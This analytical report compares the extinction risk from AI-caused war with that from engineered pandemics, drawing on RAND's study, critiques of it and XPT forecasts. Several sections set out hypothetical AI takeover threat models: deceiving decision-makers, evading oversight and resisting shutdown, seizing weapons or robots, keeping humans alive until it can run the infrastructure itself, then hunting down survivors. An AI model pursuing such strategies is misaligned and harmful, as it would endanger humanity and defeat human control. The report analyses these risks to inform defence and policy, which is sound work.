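Defences can reduce the third factor in the extinction formula, the chance of no survivors, even if they fail to protect most people. Suppose a global pandemic had a 2% chance of leaving no survivors. If protected communities had an 80% chance of surviving a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, the chance of no survivors would fall to 0.4%.

Snyder-Beattie's plan combines protective equipment, protected buildings, detection and medical treatments. The first three are meant to allow time for the treatments. Vaccines and drugs have to suit the pathogen, and a hostile designer might try to defeat them. For that reason, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that better health systems would reduce existential biological risk by only 1%, compared with 20% for smaller attacks. Filters and walls work against a much wider range of pathogens.

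The reusable respirator that Snyder-Beattie showed to 80,000 Hours removes about 99% of airborne particles. It also filters the wearer's breath, so if two people each wear one, the particles passing between them fall by a factor of about 10,000. He says it can last 20 years in storage and six months of use without new filters. He thinks protecting Norway would cost about $50 million, or roughly $9 per person. At that price, respirators for 82 million people, 1% of humanity, would cost around $730 million.

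Those people would also need food and a safe place to take off their respirators. Snyder-Beattie suggests cleaning indoor air with filters and a vapour already used in theatre fog machines. He accepts that an attack may cost thousands of times less than the defence against it, but he believes defenders could protect most people if they spent enough, because a pathogen cannot get through a sealed wall.

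Early detection makes every other defence more useful. If cases doubled every five days, detecting an outbreak 30 days sooner would catch it at one sixty-fourth of the size. A disease can spread unnoticed for decades, as HIV did. Researchers are also working on tests for threats that do not yet exist, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026) proposes one for mirror organisms.

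Refuges could protect some people by isolating them from everyone else. Remote islands already do this to some extent, but an island that depends on imports can't stay closed for long, and one infected visitor could bring the pathogen in. A refuge that people enter only after an alarm works only if the alarm comes in time. Keeping some people inside at all times, and replacing them only with people who have completed a long quarantine, would avoid that problem.

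Much of this remained a plan in the mid-2020s. By August 2025, Open Philanthropy had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on biosecurity, but most of that year's budget went to prevention. Snyder-Beattie was still looking for someone to lead a non-profit that would make and distribute respirators, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the worst cases. A year later, Guerra (2026) was still calling for a layered system of defence in *Newly created viruses are a warning*.

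Preparations for mirror life are even less advanced. Parker, Crawford and colleagues found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026) that governments had not yet set out any policy on it. RAND's *Mirror Life* treats prevention as the only reliable defence, because knowledge of how to make the organisms could spread quickly once someone succeeded. Snyder-Beattie thinks respirators might help even then, but people would need them for as long as the bacteria remained in the environment.

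### Accidents and attacks

An accidental pandemic should be much less likely than a determined attack to leave no survivors, even if accidents are more common. A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory might spread around the world, but it would reach a remote village only by chance, because no one would be trying to infect the survivors. Researchers would probably also have been studying it for some purpose other than killing as many people as possible. Mirror bacteria are the main exception, because they might keep reaching new places without anyone's help.

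A determined attacker could release a pathogen in many places, or attack again once the survivors had gathered. But very few people have wanted to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Aum Shinrikyo as a group that did, as does Ord. Thorstad says this is false, and by ÓhÉigeartaigh's account the cult meant to spare its own members.

States have had far greater means, but their leaders usually want to survive. A government might still want a pathogen as a deterrent, but Snyder-Beattie argues that nobody could safely test it, so neither its owner nor its enemies could be sure it would work. Governments do not always act sensibly, though. The Soviet Union spent heavily on smallpox weapons despite the danger to its own people.

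Human attackers would also be vulnerable to the pandemic they had started. To hunt down the last survivors, they would have to stay healthy and keep finding fuel, transport and supplies while the society that provided these fell apart.

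## What if an AI starts the war or releases the pathogen itself?

An AI system can't catch the disease it releases and doesn't need food, so it would not share the main weaknesses of human attackers. But today's AI systems depend on electricity, data centres and people who repair them, and they would soon lose all three if most of humanity died. An AI that attacked too early might therefore stop working before it had killed everyone.

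Current AI systems probably can't attempt to start a war or release a pathogen themselves. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That judgement dates from February 2026, and companies have released more capable systems since. Axios also cites recent cases of AI agents taking harmful actions on their own.

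### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organisation RAND examined whether AI could use nuclear weapons or pathogens to cause human extinction. They tested the same hypothesis for both, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have.

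In terms of the extinction formula, they took an AI's attack as given and studied only whether it could kill everyone. They excluded any disaster that left survivors, however terrible. For each tool, they worked out what an AI would have to do and what obstacles it would face. They did not estimate a probability, and Vermeer doubts that such forecasts help policymakers much.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a RAND team considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions with propaganda about an enemy or false technical signals. Or, if safeguards weakened, an AI might take control of the weapons through computer networks.

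The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Vermeer thinks some people would survive even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. The explosions could not hit everyone, because people live in too many places. If 12,000 warheads were spread evenly over the Earth's land, there would be one for about every 12,400 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Jamaica. The warheads also could not contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

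The comparison with the dinosaurs is the weakest of these arguments, because a smaller disaster might still kill everyone. But the conclusion is consistent with the famine models, in which about a billion people survive the worst war.

Pathogens appear to be the more dangerous tool. Vermeer writes that a combination of them could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that isolated communities would close themselves off. To cause extinction, the AI would still have to infect those people or kill them by other means.

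Vermeer calls pathogens a plausible extinction threat in his article, a slightly stronger claim than the one in the report the article describes. The Sociable quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Both statements can be true, and neither supports a high probability.

The team's third case was malicious geoengineering. They concluded that mass-producing very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

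An AI would need four things to succeed with any of these tools:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that do the damage
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover its plans
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail. The chance of success therefore can't exceed the chance of the least likely requirement, and how far below that it falls depends on how strongly the four are correlated. Suppose each had a 10% chance of appearing in some AI system this century. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. If a single advance brought them all at once, it would be 1 in 10. The skills of deceiving people and breaking into control systems probably would arrive together, because both draw on general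 ability. The objective of killing everyone would not necessarily come with them. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

### Does the AI have to aim at extinction?

The RAND team concluded that extinction by these tools is plausible only if someone or something is trying to cause it. This conclusion is closer than it seems to the common argument that an AI could be deadly without being hostile.

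Sienicki and Sienicki explain that more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action could help a system achieve many different goals. People who might switch it off could then prevent it from achieving them. A system that killed everyone for that reason would have the objective RAND describes, but only as a means to another goal. Sienicki and Sienicki add that capable systems need not seek power. Whether one does depends on how it works and what limits people place on it.

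An AI might also start a nuclear war by malfunctioning, for example by reporting an attack that wasn't happening. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, include faults unrelated to a system's goals among the possible causes of a loss of control. Such a fault would not lead the AI to search for survivors, so the chance of extinction would be about the same as in any other nuclear war.

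### An AI that takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, only enough people to persuade the rest that resistance is pointless. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people.

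That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. If the whole world surrendered after losing the same share of its people, an AI could take over with about a million deaths, far below the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe. In the Observatory's view, it could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. The mass deaths would come after the AI had won, when nobody could stop it.

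The Observatory also sees no reason why a future AI should limit itself to the tools RAND examined. It says RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. An AI might need little force if it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire people to do the work. The Observatory notes that RAND considers deception and unauthorised control of nuclear weapons serious risks, though RAND does not expect either to cause extinction. But the Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

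JanJoar, a reader, answered that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone, and that losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. JanJoar argued that a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so critics should give an example of a strategy that would work. But JanJoar agreed with the Observatory that RAND had probably overestimated how much robots would have to improve.

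The response was that controlling people does make it easier to kill them all. An AI that ruled a population would have no deadline, and it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, or give a small group a false reason to build weapons.

JanJoar is right that AI control doesn't make a warhead deadlier, so RAND's conclusion about a single nuclear attack still holds. But a single attack is a poor model of what an unstoppable system might do. The Observatory's reply also suggests a way round RAND's fourth requirement. RAND expected the infrastructure that AI runs on to shut down once enough people had died. A system could avoid this by keeping people alive until machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories, and attacking only then.

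The physical means might already be in place. In a separate paper, RAND raises the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants responded to an AI that controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. The participants most wanted rapid analysis of the AI and its cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand disruption, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The exercises can't show how likely a robot uprising is, but they suggest that people would have to do much of the useful work beforehand.

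The Rotterdam example is also partly reassuring, because most Dutch people survived the occupation. An AI has less reason to kill people once they can no longer threaten it, and it may still need their labour. Extinction would require another reason to kill them, or enough indifference for the AI to take the land and energy they need to live. Otherwise, people would survive but be permanently disempowered.

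Disempowerment could still end in extinction later. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that people could lose all power and die out, either quickly after a rogue AI event or gradually. A gradual extinction would hardly count as a war, even in the broad sense.

### Why survival is harder if the AI keeps going

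Nuclear winter ends after some years and most epidemics die out, so people who are isolated enough and have enough food can outlast them. An AI that kept looking for survivors would take away that advantage.

Suppose 100 separate groups survive a disaster, and each year an AI has a 5% chance of finding and destroying any given group. The chance that a group lasts *t* years is 0.95^*t*. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that none is left is

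**P(no groups left after *t* years) = (1 − 0.95^*t*)^100**

| Length of the search | Chance that no group is left |
|---|---|
| 10 years | practically zero |
| 50 years | 0.03% |
| 100 years | 55% |
| 200 years | over 99% |

The same yearly risk is very unlikely to cause human extinction within a decade but almost certain to cause it within two centuries. This supports the Observatory's point about time, if the AI keeps running and never stops searching.

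The model leaves out the founding of new groups. If each group founds another at a rate of 6% a year while the AI destroys groups at a rate of 5%, the chance that all of them ever die out is (5/6)^100, or about 1 in 83 million, under a standard model of births and deaths. If survivors start new groups no faster than the AI destroys them, all the groups are certain to die out eventually. Survival therefore depends heavily on whether people can spread faster than machines can find them. People in hiding might have to give up open fields and large settlements, which would slow their growth, while the AI might build more machines and search faster each year. But machines break down, and an AI without a working industrial economy would struggle to replace them.

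A persistent AI also makes the choice of weapon less important. Let *q* be the chance that a war or pandemic leaves no survivors on its own, and *f* the chance that an AI kills whoever remains. Then

**chance of no survivors = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *f***

The table below uses the invented values of *q* from the beginning of the report, 0.1% for a global war and 5% for a global pandemic.

| Chance that an AI kills the remaining survivors | Global war | Global pandemic | Pandemic compared with war |
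|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 5% | 50 times as likely |
| 1% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 5.4 times |
| 10% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 1.05 times |

Without the AI, a global pandemic is 50 times as likely as a global war to leave no survivors. If the AI has a 50% chance of killing whoever remains after either disaster, the two are almost equally likely to cause extinction. In both cases, the AI weakens the main argument for expecting survivors, which is that some people will be too remote for the disaster to reach.

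However, the chance *f* might differ between war and a pathogen. A nuclear war would destroy power grids and data centres along with cities, so an AI that started one might not survive it. A pathogen would leave the machines intact, though they would still lose the people who maintain them. An AI that planned far ahead would therefore have some reason to prefer a pathogen. This is probably a better argument for ranking pathogens above war than any comparison of death tolls is.

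These calculations apply only if people can't stop the AI after the disaster begins. Stix and colleagues classify losses of control by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their mildest category covers events that people can contain fairly easily. A middle category covers major damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty, and the most extreme covers events as severe and permanent as extinction. An AI that started a nuclear war before people shut it down would belong in the middle category.

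Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether control can be regained. Stix and colleagues found that several require that there be no clear path to regaining it, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. An estimate based on the European definition could include many failures that people would eventually correct, and *f* would be close to zero for those failures.

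### War, disease and AI in combination

Many other cases belong to both pathways without any AI taking over. A state losing a war might release a pathogen it had kept as a deterrent. If AI had helped cause the war, the deaths would count toward both AI-driven war and engineered pandemics. Governments' past restraint with biological weapons makes this unlikely in an ordinary war, but it is weaker evidence about a war in which a government expects to lose everything.

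AI might also give the warring states new weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists weapons more destructive than nuclear ones as one way AI could make a total war worse. If one of those weapons were a pathogen, it would be hard to separate the war from the pandemic.

A more familiar overlap is a person who deliberately causes an epidemic with help from AI and might not have managed it alone. Kempkey and colleagues, like Righetti, think AI help is likely to raise both the rate of attempts and the chance of success. If each rose by half, there would be 2.25 times as many successful attacks. Kempkey and colleagues are less sure that the attacks would be more severe, because an attacker still has to carry out the plan in the physical world.

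Small wars could add to this by giving people practical skills that are hard to learn from a computer. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to cartels have since reportedly sought drone training in Ukraine, though the attacks had already increased by then. Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill has spread this way so far, but knowledge of AI has not. The example may be weak evidence about pandemics, since a drone is far easier to copy than a biological weapon.

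War could also make an accidental epidemic more likely. Fighting might damage laboratories, drive away their staff or cut the power to their safety systems, and hospitals full of wounded people might miss the first cases. If a country's laboratories had a 1% chance of an escape each year in peacetime, and 5% of escapes became large epidemics, the yearly chance of a large epidemic would be 0.05%. If war tripled both figures, that chance would rise to 0.45%, nine times as high. The real effect could be much smaller. War also closes borders and stops flights, which might slow an epidemic, although armies and refugees can carry a disease a long way.

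A war and a pandemic together are more dangerous than either alone because each could kill people who would survive the other. RAND's team thought a capable attacker might well use several methods together. For example, a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. The team also warned that a collapsing society would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe, though that danger depends heavily on how many people are left.

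War could also lead to an AI takeover. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies under pressure might deploy AI systems they hadn't made safe. In a country worn down by a long war, AI might replace officials and officers, which would give a faulty system more information and power. The confusion of war could also make it harder to notice that something was wrong. The researchers call this the most speculative part of their work and do not try to measure the risk. The scenario also depends on weaker states obtaining very capable systems. If such a takeover ended in a pandemic, the war, the AI and the pandemic could each be considered the cause of extinction.

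### How the counting rule changes the answer

People could agree completely about the risks and still disagree about which pathway is more likely, because they could classify the overlapping cases differently. Suppose humanity could die out this century in only four ways, and everyone agreed on the chance of each. The figures are invented.

| How extinction happens | Chance per 10,000 | Does a pathogen kill people? | Does AI start it? |
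|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a war that kills by other means | 2 | No | Yes |
| AI causes a war that kills by pathogen | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| People release a pathogen | 4 | Yes | No |
| An AI releases a pathogen by itself | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **20** | **18 of the 20** | **16 of the 20** |

For the same set of outcomes, pathogens lead by 18 to 2 if we count by what kills people, but AI-caused conflict in the broad sense leads by 16 to 4 if we count by what starts the catastrophe.

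Other rules give different results. If "AI-driven war" means only a war between states, a pathogen released by the AI itself counts as an engineered pandemic, and pandemics lead by 13 to 7. Another rule would attribute to AI every case that would not have happened without it. If AI had given essential help in three of the four cases in which people release a pathogen, it would be responsible for 19 of the 20.

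The best counting rule depends on the decision. A government choosing between storing food and storing respirators should count by what kills people, because a respirator works equally well whether a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an AI released the pathogen. For a choice between stricter control of AI and better security at laboratories that only people run, it makes more sense to count by what starts the catastrophe. AI companies deciding whether to block dangerous questions need to count catastrophes that would not have happened without AI, because their safeguards could prevent some attacks that people begin.

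These rules become misleading when someone adds together totals based on different ones. An expert on pandemics might report the 18 cases in which a pathogen kills people, and an expert on AI the 16 cases that AI starts. Both would be right, but their sum is 34, while the true total is only 20. The sum counts 14 cases twice: the 5 in which AI causes a war that kills by pathogen and the 9 in which an AI releases a pathogen by itself. The correct calculation subtracts the overlap:

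**P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)**

Here that gives 18 + 16 − 14 = 20. The experts could also make the opposite mistake. If the pandemic expert leaves out everything that involves AI, and the AI expert leaves out everything that involves disease, they will report 4 and 2. Their total of 6 omits 70% of the risk because each assumed the other was counting it.

Comparing the experts' totals can mislead, even if nobody adds them together. The totals of 18 and 16 look nearly equal only because both include the same 14 cases. Among the other cases, people releasing a pathogen is twice as likely as AI causing a war that kills by other means (4 cases against 2).

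The benefits of safeguards overlap as well. Suppose better pandemic defences would halve the risk of any disaster in which a pathogen kills people, and better control of AI would halve the risk of any disaster that AI starts. The defences alone would remove 9 of the 20, and the controls alone would remove 8. If their effects were independent, the two together would remove 13.5 rather than the full 17, because each would prevent some disasters that the other would also have prevented.

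To subtract the overlap, forecasters need an estimate of it, which separate studies of AI and pandemics usually don't include. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They study each route from small wars to catastrophe separately, so they may count a shared cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities, more than once. They may also underestimate the total, because the routes can make each other worse. They don't try to calculate which error is larger. A forecaster could avoid double counting by estimating each row of a table like the one above before adding them up, though the rows that combine AI and disease would still be the hardest to estimate.

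## What probabilities have surveys and forecasters given?

Forecasters have usually estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens separately. None of the surveys below included a question about war caused by AI, so any figure for AI-driven war requires an assumption about AI's share of the other risks.

Forecasters also disagree about whether nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens are more likely to cause extinction. XPT superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely. But the tournament's experts on biological risk gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance, almost twice the 0.55% that its nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons.

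### The main estimates

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the best guesses of people at a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford. Ord published his own estimates in 2020, and the XPT followed in 2022. Two newer surveys, both discussed earlier, covered much smaller disasters. The figures below are medians, except for Ord's.

| Source | Respondents | Outcome | AI | War | Engineered pathogens |
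|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference attendees | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | All wars 4%, nuclear wars 1% | 2% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord alone | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | Nuclear war 0.1% | 3.3% |
| XPT, 2022 | 73 to 88 superforecasters | Extinction, or under 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | Nuclear weapons 0.074% | 0.01% |
| XPT, 2022 | Experts on each risk (29 on AI, 13 nuclear, 7 biological) | Extinction, or under 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | Nuclear weapons 0.55% | 1% |
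| Nuclear survey, 2024 | Experts and superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million by 2045 | Not asked | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% | Not asked |
| Biosecurity survey, 2025 | 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 in 2028 | Not asked | Not asked | 0.3%, including unaltered pathogens |

The 2008 and 2020 figures are now mostly of historical interest. Even the XPT ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

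In the 2008 survey, Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, so the medians are too high if some people left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero, as they may have. The answers suggest that attendees were more worried about new weapons than about nuclear ones. They gave all wars a 4% chance of causing extinction, nuclear wars 1%, and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology 5%, the same as superintelligent AI. The XPT asked only about nuclear weapons, so its figures leave out wars that kill everyone by other means.

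Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war. He said his estimates were meant to show the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability. Aird (2020) collected them in a database with dozens of others, including some from James Fodor's reply to Ord. Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a century and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. His figure for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's, and his figure for pandemics is more than 16,000 times lower, though part of the difference on pandemics may be because extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. Fodor asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously.

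Aird warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the estimates were also casual guesses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said of his estimate for AI, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

### How the tournament worked

The XPT collected forecasts more carefully. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts on their own, then joined teams that debated the questions and wrote up the main arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

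The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations.

According to Hadshar, forecasters with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top group had only five members. Predicting other people's opinions is also a different skill from predicting the future. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting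 one another, perhaps because many of them already knew how their colleagues thought.

The debates changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence for what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

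The organisers asked about the most severe pathogen risks in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons, because they feared that debating how a pathogen could kill everyone might produce dangerous information. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey, but only seven answered the second, which supplied the 1% figure. Comparing pathogens with AI or nuclear weapons is therefore less reliable than comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

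### Catastrophe or extinction?

The same people ranked the three risks differently when the organisers asked about a global catastrophe instead of extinction. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median, as we did earlier for nuclear weapons, gives a rough estimate of the chance that such a catastrophe leaves almost no survivors.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction ÷ catastrophe | Experts: catastrophe | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
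|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 18% | 12% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 1.9% | 8% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 1.3% | 3% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that they saw an AI catastrophe as more likely to end in extinction partly because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The experts thought nuclear weapons were much more likely than engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe, but less likely to cause extinction.

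Williams writes that every group in the tournament thought biological risk was the least likely of the three to cause extinction. The experts' medians for their own fields don't fit this, since seven biorisk experts gave 1% for biological risk and 13 nuclear experts gave 0.55% for nuclear risk. But these were different people, and the biorisk experts may have been more pessimistic in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Comparing the risks within one group, such as the superforecasters, avoids most of this problem.

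The ratios are rough because the person with the median answer on one question may not have the median answer on the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.01% and 0.1% respectively. The medians are 4% and 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 2.5%, but the median of the forecasters' own ratios (50%, 0.25% and 1%) is 1%. The two questions also differed slightly, because a slow extinction need not involve 10% of humanity dying within five years, and this probably matters most for AI.

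The experts' ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for pathogens still looks too high. They gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, a 3% chance that one would kill more than 10%, and a 1% chance of extinction. These figures imply that about three in ten pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity would kill more than 10%, and that a third of those would cause extinction. Yet the last step should be much harder, because the pathogen must then reach islands and other isolated places. Superforecasters gave 4%, 0.8% and 0.01% for the same three outcomes, which implies that one in five pathogens that kill more than 1% would kill more than 10%, but only one in 80 of those would cause extinction.

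The biorisk experts' other forecasts are also hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their forecasts of specific events with their overall estimates, or that they were thinking of something else, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They could also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

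Forecasts for AI also depend on the period they cover. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, at 0.001% against 0.0001%. For extinction by 2050, they thought AI was the more likely cause, at 0.03% against 0.01% for nuclear weapons. If powerful AI arrives sooner than they expected, AI would also overtake nuclear weapons sooner.

### Why did superforecasters put nuclear weapons above pathogens?

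The superforecasters' ranking appears to conflict with the RAND study, which found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone but could not rule out a pathogen doing so. Nobody collected written reasons for the pathogen forecasts, so any explanation is partly a guess.

Most of the difference between the superforecasters' two extinction estimates comes from how likely they thought each catastrophe was to happen. They considered a nuclear catastrophe 5 times as likely as one from an engineered pathogen (4% against 0.8%), but only about 1.5 times as likely to lead to extinction if it happened (1.9% against 1.3%). Together, these two factors produce the overall 7.4-fold difference. RAND's researchers took the attack as given, so they did not consider how likely it was to happen, which is the larger factor.

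There are good reasons to think a nuclear catastrophe is more likely. Nuclear weapons exist in large numbers and states plan to use them in some circumstances, whereas many forecasters doubted that anyone would find a contagious weapon useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that some participants also gave weight to past crises in which leaders came close to nuclear war.

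Nuclear winter may account for the small remaining disagreement with RAND about which disaster would be harder to survive. Some XPT forecasters believed even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one. Those who expected severe cooling had reason to think a war could harm people far from any target. Others pointed out that attacks would probably concentrate on the northern hemisphere and spare the Arctic and remote Pacific islands. The famine models discussed earlier support the second group's view.

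The superforecasters' estimate for pathogens was also unstable. It fell by about a factor of ten between the first survey and the second, so it started at roughly 0.1%, above their final estimate for nuclear weapons. Williams reports that people dropping out did not cause the change. They spent the months between the surveys discussing other risks and less severe epidemics, but nobody recorded what changed their minds. Their ranking of nuclear weapons above pathogens is therefore weak evidence about which is more likely to kill everyone.

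### What the forecasts imply about AI-driven war

The XPT questions covered any incident involving nuclear weapons, so they included a nuclear war that AI helped cause. Earlier, this comparison used a guess that AI might account for a fifth to a half of the risk of nuclear war. If AI-caused wars were as deadly as other nuclear wars, the same share would give these figures for extinction by 2100:

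| | AI-driven nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.015% to 0.037% | 0.01% | War, by 1.5 to 3.7 times |
| Experts | 0.11% to 0.28% | 1% | Pathogens, by 3.6 to 9 times |

For the narrow sense of AI-driven war, the answer therefore depends on whether one trusts the superforecasters or the experts. The superforecasters' figures make war the more likely cause of extinction only if AI causes more than about 14% of the nuclear risk. The experts' figures make it less likely whatever AI's share, because the experts put the entire nuclear risk below the risk from pathogens. Non-nuclear wars could add to the risk from AI-driven war, but the XPT has no figure for them.

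AI-driven war gets a higher probability of causing extinction than an engineered pandemic if the term includes a violent conflict between AI and humanity. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, compared with 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Even if only one in ten AI-caused extinctions involved such a conflict, the risk would be 0.038%, nearly four times the pathogen figure. By the experts' figures, more than a third of AI-caused extinctions would have to involve such a conflict for its risk to exceed that from engineered pathogens.

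However, the AI figure may include some engineered pandemics. XPT teams listed biological weapons among the ways an AI might kill everyone, along with nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that do not yet exist. The double counting described earlier could affect this comparison, and there is no way to correct for it using the medians.

### Who were the experts?

The groups were small, and the organisers did not choose their members at random. The 14 biorisk experts who began the tournament included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and a professor, with some holding more than one role. The Forecasting Research Institute found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members often see such risks as a priority. About 42% of the experts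 had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

The Institute told a reader that its biorisk experts were probably more worried about extinction than attendees at an ordinary health security conference would be. About half of all experts also left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters, which could have added to this effect if those who stayed were unusually interested in the subject.

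A sample of seven is also too small to locate a median precisely, even if it were random. The chance that all seven answers fall on the same side of the true median is 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 1.6%, so the range from the lowest answer to the highest has a 98.4% chance of containing the median. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest has an 87.5% chance. When people's answers differ by factors of hundreds, either range can be very wide.

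It was also hard to define who counted as an AI expert. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of them. He wrote on the online forum LessWrong that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype. He also thought the teams had too many questions to discuss any of them properly.

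### Medians, means and zeros

A median is unaffected by how far the highest estimates are from the rest. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 2%. If each forecaster were equally likely to be right, the mean would be the correct probability, because there would be a one in five chance that the true risk was 10%. The median makes more sense if the highest estimate is probably a mistake.

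Using the mean instead of the median makes a large difference in the XPT data. Among all participants who gave an estimate above zero, the mean yearly risk of extinction from AI was about nine times the median, and the mean for nuclear weapons was about 16 times the median. AI ranked first by either measure, but its risk was ten times that of nuclear weapons by the median and six times by the mean. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed a similar gap in July 2019, when the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%.

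Seven of 163 XPT forecasters, six of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Five of 157 gave zero for extinction from any cause by then. They probably meant that the chance was too small to be worth a number. These answers barely affect the median, but a single zero would make a geometric mean zero, and leaving the zeros out makes the group look slightly more worried than it was.

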